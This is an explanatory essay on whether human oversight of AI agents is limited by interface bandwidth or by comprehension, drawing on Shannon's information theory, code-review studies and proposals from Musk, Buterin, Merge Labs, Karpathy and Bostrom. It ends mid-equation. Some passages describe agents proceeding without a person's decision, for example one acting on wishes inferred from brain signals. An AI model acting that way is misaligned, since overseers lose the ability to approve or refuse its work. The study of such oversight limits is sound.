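# Is human oversight of AI limited by channel bandwidth or by comprehension?

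## What an overseer does and how the work is timed

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person monitors an AI system's work, judges it, and can correct or stop it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risks, decide and intervene. Its measure of success is how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

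A person is "in the loop" when the system cannot proceed without that person's decision. AI agents are programs that carry out many steps towards a goal on their own. For these, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists approval checkpoints alongside the looser arrangements of live monitoring and reviewing actions in batches, on the grounds that nobody can approve every action in a long chain.

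Agents produce work much faster than people can check it, and requiring a person's approval becomes harder to justify when it holds everything up. People disagree about what makes the overseer slow. One camp blames the channel, meaning everything that carries information between person and machine, such as a screen, a voice, a keyboard, or a brain-computer interface (a device that reads signals from the brain, or writes signals to it, without using muscles or senses). Another blames comprehension, a grasp of the work good enough to predict what it will do and to notice when it is wrong. A third would change what people have to understand. Comparing these positions requires a fairly exact picture of what an overseer does and a unit for measuring information.

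### One code change, from screen to decision

In an everyday case from software development, a developer asks an AI agent to add a feature, such as letting customers reset a password by text message. The agent edits several files and submits them as a proposed change, which becomes part of the product only if the developer approves it.

The machine first displays the change, usually as a "diff", a listing of the lines it has removed and added. The developer scrolls through the diff and reads it. She then has to understand what the new lines do and how they fit with the code that the diff leaves out. She judges whether the change is correct, safe and worth having. Finally, she sends back a decision by clicking a button or typing out what is wrong.

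Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. One described reviewing the diff as if a colleague had written it, starting with an overall view, then moving to the most important areas and finally to smaller things. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, so the interviews are better evidence of how developers do this work than of how common any habit is.

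Reviewers take in, understand and judge a change in short, repeated cycles before they send anything back to the machine. In *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers carry out 25 reviews from their own queues. They typically built up context before inspecting the code. To evaluate a change, they added it to their mental picture of the system and compared the result with the solution they had expected and the one they considered ideal. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) also describes reviewers orienting themselves before they read the code and making decisions throughout the review.

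Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed felt they had to re-read everything each time an agent fixed something, because it might have changed other things along the way.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), written with patent examination, court filings and peer review in mind, divides the reviewer's time differently, into triage, judgment and response. Triage means working out what kind of statement a passage is, and so which standard applies to it (truth for a factual report, plausibility for an inference). Judgment means applying that standard. Response is whatever the institution must then do, such as drafting a reasoned rejection. In the code example the response may be a single click, but a rejection can take real work to compose, and most of that work is thinking about what to write rather than typing.

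An overseer also has more to take in when the agent has more freedom. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list what the overseer of a running agent may have to follow: its written reasoning, the tools it picks and the inputs it gives them, its plans, its exchanges with other software components, and the content it produces. At each approval, the overseer should also keep in mind the agent's goal, its current state and what it has already done.

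### Bandwidth, latency and comprehension

Bandwidth is how much information a channel can carry per second. Latency is the delay between sending a message and getting an answer. Bandwidth, latency and comprehension can each fail while the other two are fine, but people use "speed" to mean both bandwidth and latency, and often comprehension too.

Suppose the developer reviews the password change on her phone while riding a train. She knows this code well, so she understands what she sees, and the connection responds at once. But her bandwidth is poor because the screen fits a dozen short lines and she has to type her comments with her thumbs.

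Suppose the reviewer now has a desk and two large monitors, but the agent runs in a system that collects reviewers' questions and answers them overnight. She can see the whole change and follows it easily. When she asks why the reset code expires after an hour, she gets an answer the next morning. This delay is latency, and a third monitor would not shorten it. In other work, a delay can make oversight useless. Gaube and colleagues count timeliness among the conditions for successful monitoring, since a warning that arrives just before the failure leaves nobody time to act.

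The third failure comes from the interviews themselves. One developer had shipped a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," the developer told the interviewers, while admitting to being no judge of Go. The channel worked, since every character arrived and the decision went back without trouble. The feature worked, so there is no reason to think the approval was a mistake, but it is hard to see how the developer would have noticed a subtle mistake in the code. Another developer in the same group also read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on this person to know exactly what each line did. A log of lines viewed and buttons pressed would look much the same for both developers.

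Philosophers and psychologists who study oversight make a related distinction. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts an earlier account on which an effective overseer needs "causal power", the means to intervene, and "epistemic access", enough knowledge to recognise when intervention is called for. The account also requires self-control and the right intentions, since a tired or indifferent overseer is of little use. The newcomer to Go had the means to intervene but little of the knowledge needed to recognise when to do so. Gaube and colleagues divide the knowledge requirement further. The relevant signs must be available, and the person must detect them and interpret them correctly. A better channel clearly helps with availability and may help with detection. Roughly, the two camps disagree about whether it also helps with interpretation.

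### Bits, entropy and predictable text

Bandwidth is usually measured in bits per second. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1948) treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages, and measured its information by how many possibilities the selection rules out. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit. A choice among eight such options carries 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining options, are enough to identify the chosen one. In general, a choice among $n$ equally likely options carries $\log_2 n$ bits.

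Shannon's example was the teletype, a machine with 32 symbols. Each symbol can carry at most 5 bits, so a line that sends ten symbols a second has a capacity of 50 bits per second. How much information the line carries depends on what people send, and it is far below capacity if they send one symbol nearly all the time.

To handle unequal chances Shannon defined entropy, the average information in a choice whose options have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$:

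$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

With eight equally likely options this gives 3 bits again. Suppose instead that one of the eight comes up 93 times in 100 and each of the others once. The entropy drops to about 0.56 bits, although there are still eight options. The same arithmetic applies to the developer's decision. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and if she approves 99 changes in 100, her answers carry an average of about 0.08 bits each, however long she spends on them.

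Ordinary text is partly predictable, and a letter that the reader could have guessed adds little information. If all 26 letters were equally likely at every position, English would carry 4.7 bits per letter. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon estimated the actual figure with a guessing game. A person guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time and was told the right letter after each mistake. In one run the player guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly, counting spaces, and most of the errors fell at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. From a version in which the player could see about 100 characters of preceding text, Shannon estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. A page of 2,000 characters therefore carries about 2,000 bits, rather than the 9,400 it would carry if all letters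 were equally likely.

Large language models are trained on much the same task, predicting the next piece of text. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used four of them to repeat the measurement. The results were within Shannon's bounds with 100 characters of context, and they kept falling slowly as the context grew to roughly 10,000 characters of web text. The later parts of a long document carry fewer bits per letter than its opening, because the reader has more to predict from.

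Code is even more predictable than English. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports that, under simple statistical models, Java has an entropy 3 to 4 bits lower than English per word or symbol. Measured in bits alone, a code change therefore gives an overseer little to take in.

Bits measure only how surprising a message is. Shannon set meaning aside from the start as "irrelevant to the engineering problem", which was right for telephone lines, but an overseer has to consider it. If the agent changes a "less than" sign to "less than or equal to" in the line that checks whether a reset code has expired, the edit carries only a few bits. But deciding whether it is right may mean finding out how three other parts of the program count time.

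Surprise is still a decent hint about where to look. Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015), in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, examined 8,296 bug fixes in ten Java projects and found that faulty lines were on average less predictable than other lines and became more predictable once fixed. Inspecting the most surprising lines first found bugs about as efficiently as using established bug-finding tools. But this is a tendency across thousands of lines, and many odd-looking lines are correct, while a faulty line can look ordinary.

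Bandwidth and comprehension are not wholly independent, because a reader who knows more can predict more of a text and so needs less information from the channel. Shannon's players guessed so well because they knew English, and someone fluent in Go can predict most lines of a Go program that would repeatedly surprise a newcomer.

### How the stages add up

When stages follow one another, their times add up, so speeding up one stage can save at most the time that stage took. Suppose that displaying the change, reading it off the screen and sending the answer take up a tenth of the time the developer spends on it. A channel that took no time would save her that tenth. If those stages took up nine tenths, the same channel would let her handle ten times as many changes.

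People begin to understand a text while they are still reading it. To the extent that stages overlap, the slowest one limits the overall speed, and speeding up any other stage saves even less time than it would if the stages ran one after another.

A developer waiting for an agent's answer can turn to another change in the meantime, so latency need not use up her working hours, but it does delay the agent. Shorter delays could therefore reduce the time agents spend waiting for people without increasing the amount of work people can judge.

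That amount is their oversight capacity, meaning how much AI work a person can judge per hour at a stated level of accuracy. Naito proposes a matching constraint for institutions, as a hypothesis without measured values. The total reviewer time needed to check every item at the required depth must not exceed the reviewer time available. If it does, some items go unreviewed or every item gets a less thorough review. Naito cites patent offices as an example of the second outcome. Examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. The definition of capacity has to include accuracy because counting only decisions per hour would have made this look like an improvement.

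The two camps predict opposite results if the bandwidth between the developer and the agent is doubled and nothing else changes. If the channel is the limit, she should get through nearly twice as many changes while catching the same share of the errors. If comprehension is the limit, she should get through barely any more changes without missing more errors, because she still has to work out what each change does after it has fully arrived.

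Bandwidth and comprehension could each be the limit over different ranges. Moving from the phone to the desk might well double what the developer can review, but a still faster interface might add almost nothing, because by then understanding takes up most of her time. A fair test has to start from the screens and keyboards overseers already use and count the errors they catch as well as the changes they approve.

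## The case that faster interfaces would keep people in the loop

The developer who moved from a phone to a desk could review more changes because she had a better channel. Some technologists expect further gains of this kind to keep people involved with AI systems that work far faster than they do, but they disagree about what to improve. Elon Musk wants people to send more bits per second. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, wants less delay and effort between a question and its answer. Others think microphones, cameras and better pictures on ordinary screens would help a great deal without touching the brain.

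### Musk's bandwidth argument

Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, has said that a high-bandwidth interface to the brain "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem", as Teslarati quotes him. The control problem is how to keep a powerful AI doing what people want. He expanded on this in August 2024 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Neuralink and the Future of Humanity*. He argued that human output averages less than one bit per second, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates that many tokens (words or pieces of words) in a day. Computers, he said, might exchange terabits (trillions of bits) per second. He said that even in the most benign future, an AI would find talking to a person "like talking to a tree" and would get bored waiting for a few words.

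The argument does not depend on AI feeling bored. If a system can complete thousands of steps while a person speaks one sentence, every pause to wait for that person delays the work, and whoever runs the system has a reason to remove the pauses.

Musk's calculation treats a token as one bit, which is too low. On Shannon's estimates, an English word carries roughly 4 to 8 bits. Musk's average of one bit per second is still about right, since a person would have to produce roughly 11,000 to 22,000 words a day to reach it. But that average includes sleep, meals and silence, so it measures how much people use the channel, which may be far less than the channel can carry.

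Musk hoped that Neuralink might reach a megabit (a million bits) per second in about five years. At that rate a person could send the equivalent of 500 pages of English every second. It isn't clear what anyone would use that capacity for, and an overseer's answers are usually short. Suppose the developer spends twenty minutes on a change and then types a 500-character rejection. The rejection carries about 500 bits, so typing it takes 50 seconds at Musk's figure of 10 bits per second. An implant that sent it instantly would save about 4% of her time.

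Musk's better argument is that speaking itself takes work. A speaker has to guess what the listener already has in mind, compress a concept into a few syllables, and hope the listener rebuilds something close to it. Musk thinks much of the brain's effort goes into this compression. A reviewer who senses that a change fits badly with the rest of the system does have to put that sense into sentences, which can be hard. An implant that transmitted the concept itself would save her from composing the sentences as well as typing them. Nobody has built such a device, and the idea assumes that the concept is complete before she finds words for it, but people often discover what they think is wrong with a piece of work by trying to write it down.

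Musk partly concedes this, telling Fridman that compression may be helpful because people who can say only a few things have to distil what matters most. With a higher data rate, he expected communication to become "far more verbose", just as programs grew bloated once computers had memory to spare. He would still take the extra capacity, as people do with computers. The trade is worse for an overseer than for a computer owner, because she has to read whatever the AI agent sends, and padding uses up her time.

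Most of the information an overseer handles flows from the machine to the person, but Musk has tended to stress the opposite direction. According to thevergetoday, he said in a 2017 speech in Dubai that merging with machines was mostly about bandwidth, "particularly output". When he and Fridman discussed people communicating with each other through implants, he did add that the recipient would need one too, or would be unable to absorb the signals fast enough. That assumes a brain can absorb meaning as fast as an implant can deliver it. In support, Musk said that people who get used to listening to podcasts at one and a half times normal speed find normal speed painfully slow. Fridman wondered aloud whether he could understand anything at ten times normal speed.

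### How much bandwidth a will needs

When Fridman asked what use people would be to a superintelligent species, Musk answered that there is some argument for them as a "source of will". He described the brain as having an old limbic system, which supplies appetites and drives, and a much smarter cortex that works mostly to satisfy them. Phones and computers already form a third layer that serves the other two. On this view, a benign AI would also serve human wants, which would give it something to do, even though it would be far more intelligent than people.

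This role needs very little bandwidth if having a will means choosing among options. Picking one plan out of a million takes about 20 bits, or two seconds of typing at Musk's rate. Describing in detail what someone wants takes more. A ten-page brief contains about 20,000 bits and would take just over half an hour to type, while a megabit implant could send it in a fiftieth of a second. But the implant could do so only for someone who had already worked out all ten pages, and few people know that much about what they want when they start a project. They find out by looking at drafts and objecting to them, so someone whose will is to guide a long project needs to take in plenty of information.

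Being a source of will is also a weaker position than being an overseer, because a person can want things and get them without being able to tell whether the machine acted safely. Musk has become less hopeful about control. In a July 2026 interview, The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI*, he expected that people would no longer be in control in ten years. The implants are unlikely to be widespread much sooner. In 2024 he said that Neuralink would consider healthy customers only after thousands of patients had used the device for years with minimal risk.

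### Buterin on delay and effort

Buterin supports brain-computer interfaces because he worries that AI could leave people with little power. His essay "My techno-optimism" replied to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, and Fortune (2023) described it as endorsing rapid technological progress in general while calling for more caution about AI. Buterin argued that unless a world government could police every small group with a few processors, somebody would eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, and people using handheld tools could not compete with it. He therefore wanted much closer cooperation between people and computers, starting with brain-computer interfaces. ForkLog reports that he wants a future in which people keep a meaningful influence on the world instead of living as something like pets.

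He expected the interfaces to cut the communication loop between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, and to greatly reduce the mental effort of getting a computer to gather facts, make suggestions or carry out a plan.

The first benefit, lower latency, is small for ordinary reviewing. If the developer asks the agent twenty questions about a change and waits three seconds for each answer, cutting each wait to milliseconds saves her about a minute. Lower latency would matter more in work that consists of many rapid exchanges, such as steering a vehicle or fending off a cyberattack.

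Lower effort could matter more, and it is probably the best reason to expect a brain interface to improve judgment as well as speed. Reviewers leave questions unasked because phrasing them takes effort. The developer may wonder whether another part of the program also reads the reset codes, then move on without searching. If wondering alone brought up the answer, she might check fifty such points instead of twenty and catch more mistakes. She would still have to understand all fifty answers and rely on a machine for them.

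Neither benefit closes a thousandfold gap in thinking speed. A person's decision would reach the machine sooner, but making it would take as long as before. Buterin seems to accept this, because his roadmap goes on to biological improvements to the brain and eventually to uploading minds to computers. Those later steps would speed up the thinking itself. He treats the interface as the first step and does not present it as enough to keep unmodified people level with the machines.

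### Merge Labs and the decoding of intent

In January 2026, OpenAI joined the $252 million first funding round of Merge Labs, a company developing brain-computer interfaces (Core Memory, *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*). OpenAI wrote in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that technology becomes more powerful each time people gain "a more direct way to express intent", and that Merge aims to connect with the brain at "much higher bandwidth". Its reasons concerned usefulness, and it did not mention oversight. Alex Blania, one of Merge's founders, told Core Memory that such an interface was as important as artificial general intelligence because it would make that technology meaningful to people.

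Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a co-founder of Merge in a personal capacity, has given a reason more closely tied to control. In a 2017 blog post, quoted in Bashkansky's *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026), he called a merge "probably our best-case scenario", arguing that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes a harsher view among Silicon Valley investors, who expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. In that case, people without a device could lose their place in the loop to people who have one.

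Merge plans to read the brain with ultrasound, which penetrates centimetres rather than the millimetres electrodes reach, and to add proteins that would make neural activity easier to detect. Core Memory notes that most of this technology is not yet ready even for a mainstream medical device. Blania expects the work to take many years.

OpenAI expects high-bandwidth interfaces to rely on AI that can interpret a person's intent from "limited and noisy signals". This matters for oversight because the less information a brain signal carries, the more of the message the interpreting model has to fill in from its own predictions. For the developer who approves 99 changes in 100, a decoder that had learned her habits could report "approve" every time and be right 99% of the time without using her brain signals. But it would miss every change she meant to reject, and the purpose of her review is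 to stop those changes.

Bashkansky's essay describes how this might work in practice. She resigned from OpenAI in July 2026 to join Conduit, a start-up that trains models to turn brain activity into text, using headbands instead of implants. She says the decoded text is getting closer in meaning to what people actually wrote, and that this improvement is linear in the logarithm of the hours of data. If one gain took ten times as much data, the next equal gain would take ten times as much again. She doesn't think decoding has to be perfect, because she expects a language model to use context to interpret a vague thought, much as a navigation system can use the map and the route to locate a car from a weak satellite signal.

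She calls the result "literally a human-in-the-loop vision of the future". In her sketch of a morning in 2027, she glances for ten seconds at each part of an agent's work, feels confused by the labels on a plot, and the headband sends a request to fix them. This would be a pleasant way to give feedback, and it removes nearly all the effort that Buterin hoped to remove. But the agent has already been working alone for more than a day. Later, while she makes coffee and briefly thinks of a lunch the next day, the agent infers that she would like another chart updated and starts on it. The work goes ahead without her decision, so by the usual definition she is not in the loop, and she has no obvious moment at which to refuse.

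### Conversation without turns

The most developed version of the argument, which doesn't depend on brain signals, comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models*, published in May 2026. It argues that AI companies' focus on autonomous work pushes people out "because the interface has no room for them", even though the work still needs them. Users can rarely specify everything they want in advance, so good results depend on clarifying and correcting along the way.

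Ordinary chat models make that awkward because they take turns. The model receives nothing while the developer types, and nothing new while it answers unless she interrupts it. Thinking Machines Lab calls this a "bandwidth bottleneck" and compares it to settling a crucial disagreement by email instead of in person. The lab says the narrow channel limits how much of a person's judgment reaches the model and how much of the model's work the person can understand.

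Its model, TML-Interaction-Small, works in slices of 200 milliseconds. In each slice it processes the latest sound, video or text and produces 200 milliseconds of its own output, which may be silence. Suppose the developer says that reset codes should last an hour, then corrects herself to ten minutes. The model receives the correction as she makes it and can adjust at once, even while talking. It can also start speaking on its own, as in one of the company's examples, where a user asks it to say when they have written a bug.

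A model that must respond every fifth of a second has no time for long reasoning, so the company splits the job between two models. The interaction model stays in the conversation. When a request needs more thought, the interaction model passes the whole conversation to a background model, which can take longer to reason, search and use tools. The background model sends back results as it produces them, and the interaction model works them into the conversation at a suitable moment. Meanwhile, the developer can ask questions or change her mind.

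Thinking Machines Lab compared its model with other voice models on the delay before each model takes its turn and on Audio MultiChallenge, which tests intelligence and instruction-following in spoken conversation. The settings in brackets show how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Turn-taking delay (seconds) | Audio MultiChallenge score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TML-Interaction-Small | 0.40 | 43.4 |
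| Gemini-3.1-flash-live (minimal) | 0.57 | 26.8 |
| GPT-realtime-1.5 | 0.59 | 34.7 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-live (high) | 0.94 | 36.1 |
| GPT-realtime-2.0 (minimal) | 1.18 | 37.6 |
| GPT-realtime-2.0 (xhigh) | 1.63 | 48.5 |

The new model is the fastest in the table, and only the slowest model scores higher. Both rival models with two settings score higher on the slower setting. Pike explains in *Building for Voice In, Visuals Out* that applications usually reach delays of around 200 milliseconds by using rather small models, which are much less capable than the best text models. Thinking Machines Lab had larger models in May 2026, but they were too slow to serve this way. The person therefore talks to the quick model while a slower one does the hard work in the background. When the developer asks why the code expires after ten minutes, the answer may come from a model that shares the background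 model's context but did not do the reasoning.

The shorter delay hardly adds to the number of changes a developer can review, since going from 1.18 seconds to 0.40 saves 78 seconds over a hundred exchanges. The larger benefit would come from catching misunderstandings early. If the agent starts building password resets for the wrong group of customers and she is watching and talking to it, she can stop it in the first minute, before it produces two hours of useless code for someone to review. But she has to be present while the agent works, so an hour of her supervision covers an hour of one agent's work, and the agent can move only as fast as she can follow. Continuous audio and video also quickly fill the model's context, which makes long sessions difficult.

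The benchmarks all measure the model, not whether people oversee it better through a real-time interface. One plays the model prerecorded speech and checks how it handles interruptions and background talk. Others stream video and check whether it counts repeated exercises correctly or says "start" and "stop" when someone begins and ends an action. A test of the company's claim about people would give reviewers the same agent and the same planted mistakes, have half of them talk with it in real time and half use ordinary chat, and count the mistakes each group caught per hour. Without such a test, the claim that the interface pushes people out of the loop is only plausible, and it comes from a company that sells the proposed solution.

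### Pictures as a faster way to check

In June 2025, in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later led computer vision at Tesla, described work with AI as a loop in which the machine generates and the person verifies. He wanted the loop to run as fast as possible, and his first proposal was to speed up the checking with visual interfaces. Reading text is effortful, he said, while looking at things is fun and "a highway to your brain". He gave the example of a diff that shows deleted lines in red and added lines in green, with one keystroke to accept the change and another to reject it.

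Although the metaphor is about bandwidth, the example shows an improvement in legibility, meaning how easily a person can check a piece of work in the form in which it is presented. A coloured diff conveys no more information than two plain listings of the old and new code, but it spares the reader a line-by-line comparison, which the computer has already done.

Karpathy took the idea further in *On HTML as the current best default for LLM output*, a post from May 2026. He wanted people to speak to AI systems and get pictures back, because about a third of the brain handles vision. He called vision the "10-lane superhighway" for information. He described a progression from raw text to formatted text, then to web pages with graphics and interactive parts, and eventually to interactive video that a neural network generates directly. He thought this approach could bring significant progress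 well before anyone needed a brain implant.

Interactive pages could help with mistakes that are hard to see in code. In a diff, the change from "less than" to "less than or equal to" in the expiry check is a single extra character. On a page with a slider for the time, the developer could move to the exact moment of expiry and see whether the code still works. She would understand the effect of the change in seconds, if the page behaves exactly as the program does. If the same agent wrote the code and the page, one misunderstanding could make both wrong. Generated video would be riskier still, because a network can draw plausible frames without following the program's rules. Karpathy lists how to mix exact software with generated images among the open questions.

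He offers his own experience as evidence, without measurements, and it includes a limit on how much code he can check. In the 2025 talk he said a 1,000-line diff was of no use to him. The lines arrive instantly, but he remains the bottleneck because he has to make sure they do the right thing and introduce no bugs or security problems. His second proposal was therefore to keep the AI "on the leash" by asking for small, concrete changes and checking each one, which slows the machine to a pace the person can follow.

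By the spring of 2026, the agents had improved so much that Karpathy could not remember when he had last corrected one. He still felt that he was becoming a bottleneck, but by then the hard part was knowing what to build, why it was worth doing and how to direct the agents. He told the investment firm Sequoia in an interview that "you can’t outsource your understanding," as quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. He took the line from a tweet that had impressed him, according to jc-aiwiki's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*.

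## The case that understanding sets the pace

Karpathy's 1,000-line diff reached him instantly, but he still had to work out whether it did the right thing. People who think comprehension limits oversight believe most cases are like this, and that a faster channel mainly adds to the backlog of unreviewed material.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument in the second chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). As niplav points out in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, people cite that chapter against Musk's plan for keeping AI under control, although it addresses a different question. Bostrom asked which technologies might produce an intelligence far beyond the human level, and concluded that brain-computer interfaces probably would not. An overseer needs much less intelligence than that, so his reasons matter more here than his conclusion.

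### Bostrom's argument, step by step

Bostrom argues that a healthy person who wants more information can look at a screen, without the risk of infection or brain bleeding from an implant. The retina can send nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is very good at extracting meaning from that stream.

Bostrom's second step is that human thinking depends much more on how quickly the brain makes sense of data than on how quickly data arrive. Receiving data faster would do little for thinking or learning unless the brain also got better at interpreting them. Almost all of the brain is involved in that interpretation, so the upgrade would amount to a "whole brain prosthesis", which he regards as another name for artificial general intelligence. Anyone who could build one would have no reason to put it inside a person, since "a computer might as well have a metal casing as one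 of bone".

Bostrom's figure for the retina may be too high. *The restless brain*, a paper on the brain's spontaneous activity, puts the flow out of the eye at about a million bits per second. Only about 10,000 of those reach the input layer of the visual cortex, and estimates for conscious sight are 100 bits per second or less. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* summarises Zheng and Meister's estimate for human behaviour as a whole, which is about 10 bits per second. These lower figures don't weaken Bostrom's argument, because the flow shrinks inside the head, where a better screen cannot help. An implant wired straight into the cortex might deliver some of the detail that the optic nerve leaves out, but a developer reading a diff can already see every character.

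Bostrom also answers Musk's hope of transmitting concepts without words. Computers can exchange files because they share formats, but each brain builds its own patterns for a concept from its own experience. Two brains therefore need a common set of symbols, which language provides. An interface could translate between them only if it could match, in real time, the patterns that mean the same thing in each brain. Bostrom thought that would probably take human-level AI.

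In 2014 that was a good reason to drop the idea. It is a weaker reason now that AI is so capable, and both OpenAI and Conduit are counting on AI models to interpret brain signals. But an overseer who received an agent's reasoning this way would be relying on a second AI's account of that reasoning, with no text to check it against.

### Whether a partial upgrade could help

The weak point in Bostrom's argument is its last step. Making sense of information may well involve almost all of the brain, but a tool that replaces much less than that could still help. Suppose the developer spends twenty minutes reviewing a change, including five minutes looking up how other parts of the program work or finding details she has read and forgotten. An outside memory that supplied each fact as she needed it would cut the review to fifteen minutes, so she could review a third more changes in the same time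 with the same brain.

Several gains on niplav's list are of this kind, such as quick lookup of facts, more reliable long-term memory and handing simple tasks to a computer. Another is a larger working memory, which might hold about eleven items at once instead of about seven. This could help a reviewer a good deal. To judge the new expiry check, for example, the developer has to keep in mind how three other parts of the program count time, and she may lose track of one while reading another.

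Bostrom's chapter describes a brain implant that improved memory in rats. Researchers put electrodes into one area of a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain that handles memory, and trained a processor to tell which of two levers the rat was remembering. The processor then sent an especially clear version of the signal to the next area. The implant restored the memory when the researchers blocked the natural connection between the two areas, and it could also raise the rat's performance above its normal level. But a choice between two levers is only one bit. Bostrom wondered whether the method would work with many memories, and whether the rats would have gained anything if they could have used pen and paper.

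The remark about pen and paper is a better objection than the one about replacing the whole brain. The developer can already keep the relevant files open on a second monitor, search the program in a moment and ask an agent to run a calculation. For output, Bostrom noted that an implant that picked up a healthy person's inner speech would do roughly the job of a microphone and speech-recognition software. The implant's remaining advantage is that it saves effort, which was also the best part of Buterin's case. If the developer already has good tools, it would save perhaps one of those five minutes.

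Some partial brain upgrades have no equivalent in external tools. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, doubts that linking brains to computers would do much for hard thinking, because nobody knows how to write code that transforms signals in ways useful to a brain. Neurons, however, can organise themselves when connected to other neurons, so his *Prosthetic connectivity* (2022) proposes adding connections between areas of the same brain. Long-range wiring makes up about half the volume of a human brain and about a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that it matters for intelligence. He guesses that metal wires or optical fibres would carry signals faster and take up less room.

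The obstacles are severe. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and he thinks a major effect would probably take more than a million. Today's electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from. If the idea worked, it would refute Bostrom's last step, since it improves a brain without replacing it. It would not support Musk's position, because the new wires connect one part of the person to another and leave the channel to the machine unchanged.

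Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, also argued that the bottleneck is the speed of human thought. His *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023) answered *We have to Upgrade*, a post arguing that people will lose control of AI unless they become superintelligent. He wrote that an AI trying to help would understand people perfectly well through speech, and that an AI people did not trust should not have access to their brains at all. He also doubted that implants could greatly improve an adult's intelligence, because many of the differences between people arise while the brain is developing.

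His two cases leave out the one overseers usually face, an agent that is mostly helpful and sometimes wrong. The developer needs to question such an agent closely, and the hard part is noticing which answer doesn't fit.

### Bonobos with the same senses

In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, Serruya responds to investors who expect brain implants to make healthy people more capable. "A bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo," he writes. He argues that bonobos and humans already have much the same input and output, with similar eyes and ears, hands that move in similar ways and vocal tracts that can make a similar range of sounds. In his account, they differ in the processing between input and output, because humans evolved a more elaborate prefrontal cortex, a larger cerebellum and circuits specialised for language.

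The comparison with bonobos is good evidence that bandwidth alone is not enough for understanding. A bonobo at the developer's desk would receive every character of the diff and understand none of it. The comparison is weaker evidence about people, who have the brain circuits that bonobos lack but might be short of information. The developer reviewing on her phone was short of information, and a larger screen helped her.

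A comparison between people with and without writing suggests the opposite. Their brains are the same, yet writing lets people check long calculations and build on the work of strangers, so external tools can evidently do a great deal for a brain that is able to use them. But writing helped mainly by letting people store their thoughts and review them at their own pace, not by making words arrive faster. Serruya doesn't rule out augmentation either. He wants to grow additional brain-like circuitry that develops alongside a person's own brain, which would improve the machinery that does the understanding.

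### Understanding, judgment and attention

"Comprehension" is often shorthand for three limits: understanding (building a model of the work), judgment (weighing what matters) and attention (staying engaged). A review of the password change can fail on any of them. A developer may not understand the change well enough to predict what happens when a customer enters a code just as it expires. Another may predict this correctly but not know whether an hour is too long for a code that gives access to a bank account, because she has to weigh the customer's convenience against the risk of theft. A third could settle both questions but might approve the change unread because it is the fortieth that day.

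Interfaces can probably help most with attention. A display can highlight the two lines that matter, hold back routine messages and stop the developer from approving a change she hasn't scrolled through. But the same channel can also wear out her attention by giving her more to look at, as people who supervise agents have found. And attention isn't enough if she doesn't understand the work. She may notice at once that customers can't log in but have no idea which assumption failed.

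An interface can help with understanding by presenting work in a better form, as Karpathy's slider would, or by answering questions. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) tested whether being able to ask questions helps. People read code, sometimes with an AI assistant and sometimes without, and then answered four questions about it. The assistant had no detectable effect on their scores. Readers answered all four questions correctly 50% of the time with it and 58.3% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

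The assistant raised the readers' mental workload on an objective measure, though they did not report working harder. They had to divide their effort between the code and the conversation about it, and their reactions were still slower during the quiz, after the assistant was gone. The result covers one kind of assistant and code of limited difficulty, so a better tool might do better, but it is evidence against the hope that easy access to answers leads to understanding by itself.

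A better channel helps judgment the least. A computer can estimate how many accounts thieves would break into if codes lasted an hour and how many customers would give up if codes lasted ten minutes. It can deliver both numbers instantly. Someone still has to decide how many customers it is worth frustrating to prevent one stolen account, and people often need time, or an argument with a colleague, to work out their answer.

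### Two channels in series

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) gives a mathematical version of the claim that a person's mind can limit what a machine learns from them. It treats a person who rates answers, or gives other feedback used to train AI models, as two channels in sequence. The person first turns what they really want, $U$, into an internal judgment, $H$, and then expresses that judgment as feedback, $Y$. The model receives only $Y$ and the context, $S$, which everyone can see.

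The model uses Shannon's mutual information, written $I(U;Y)$, which is the number of bits that $Y$ reveals about $U$. Because the feedback depends on the person's wishes only through the judgment,

$$I(U;Y \mid S) \le \min\{\,I(U;H \mid S),\ I(H;Y \mid S)\,\}$$

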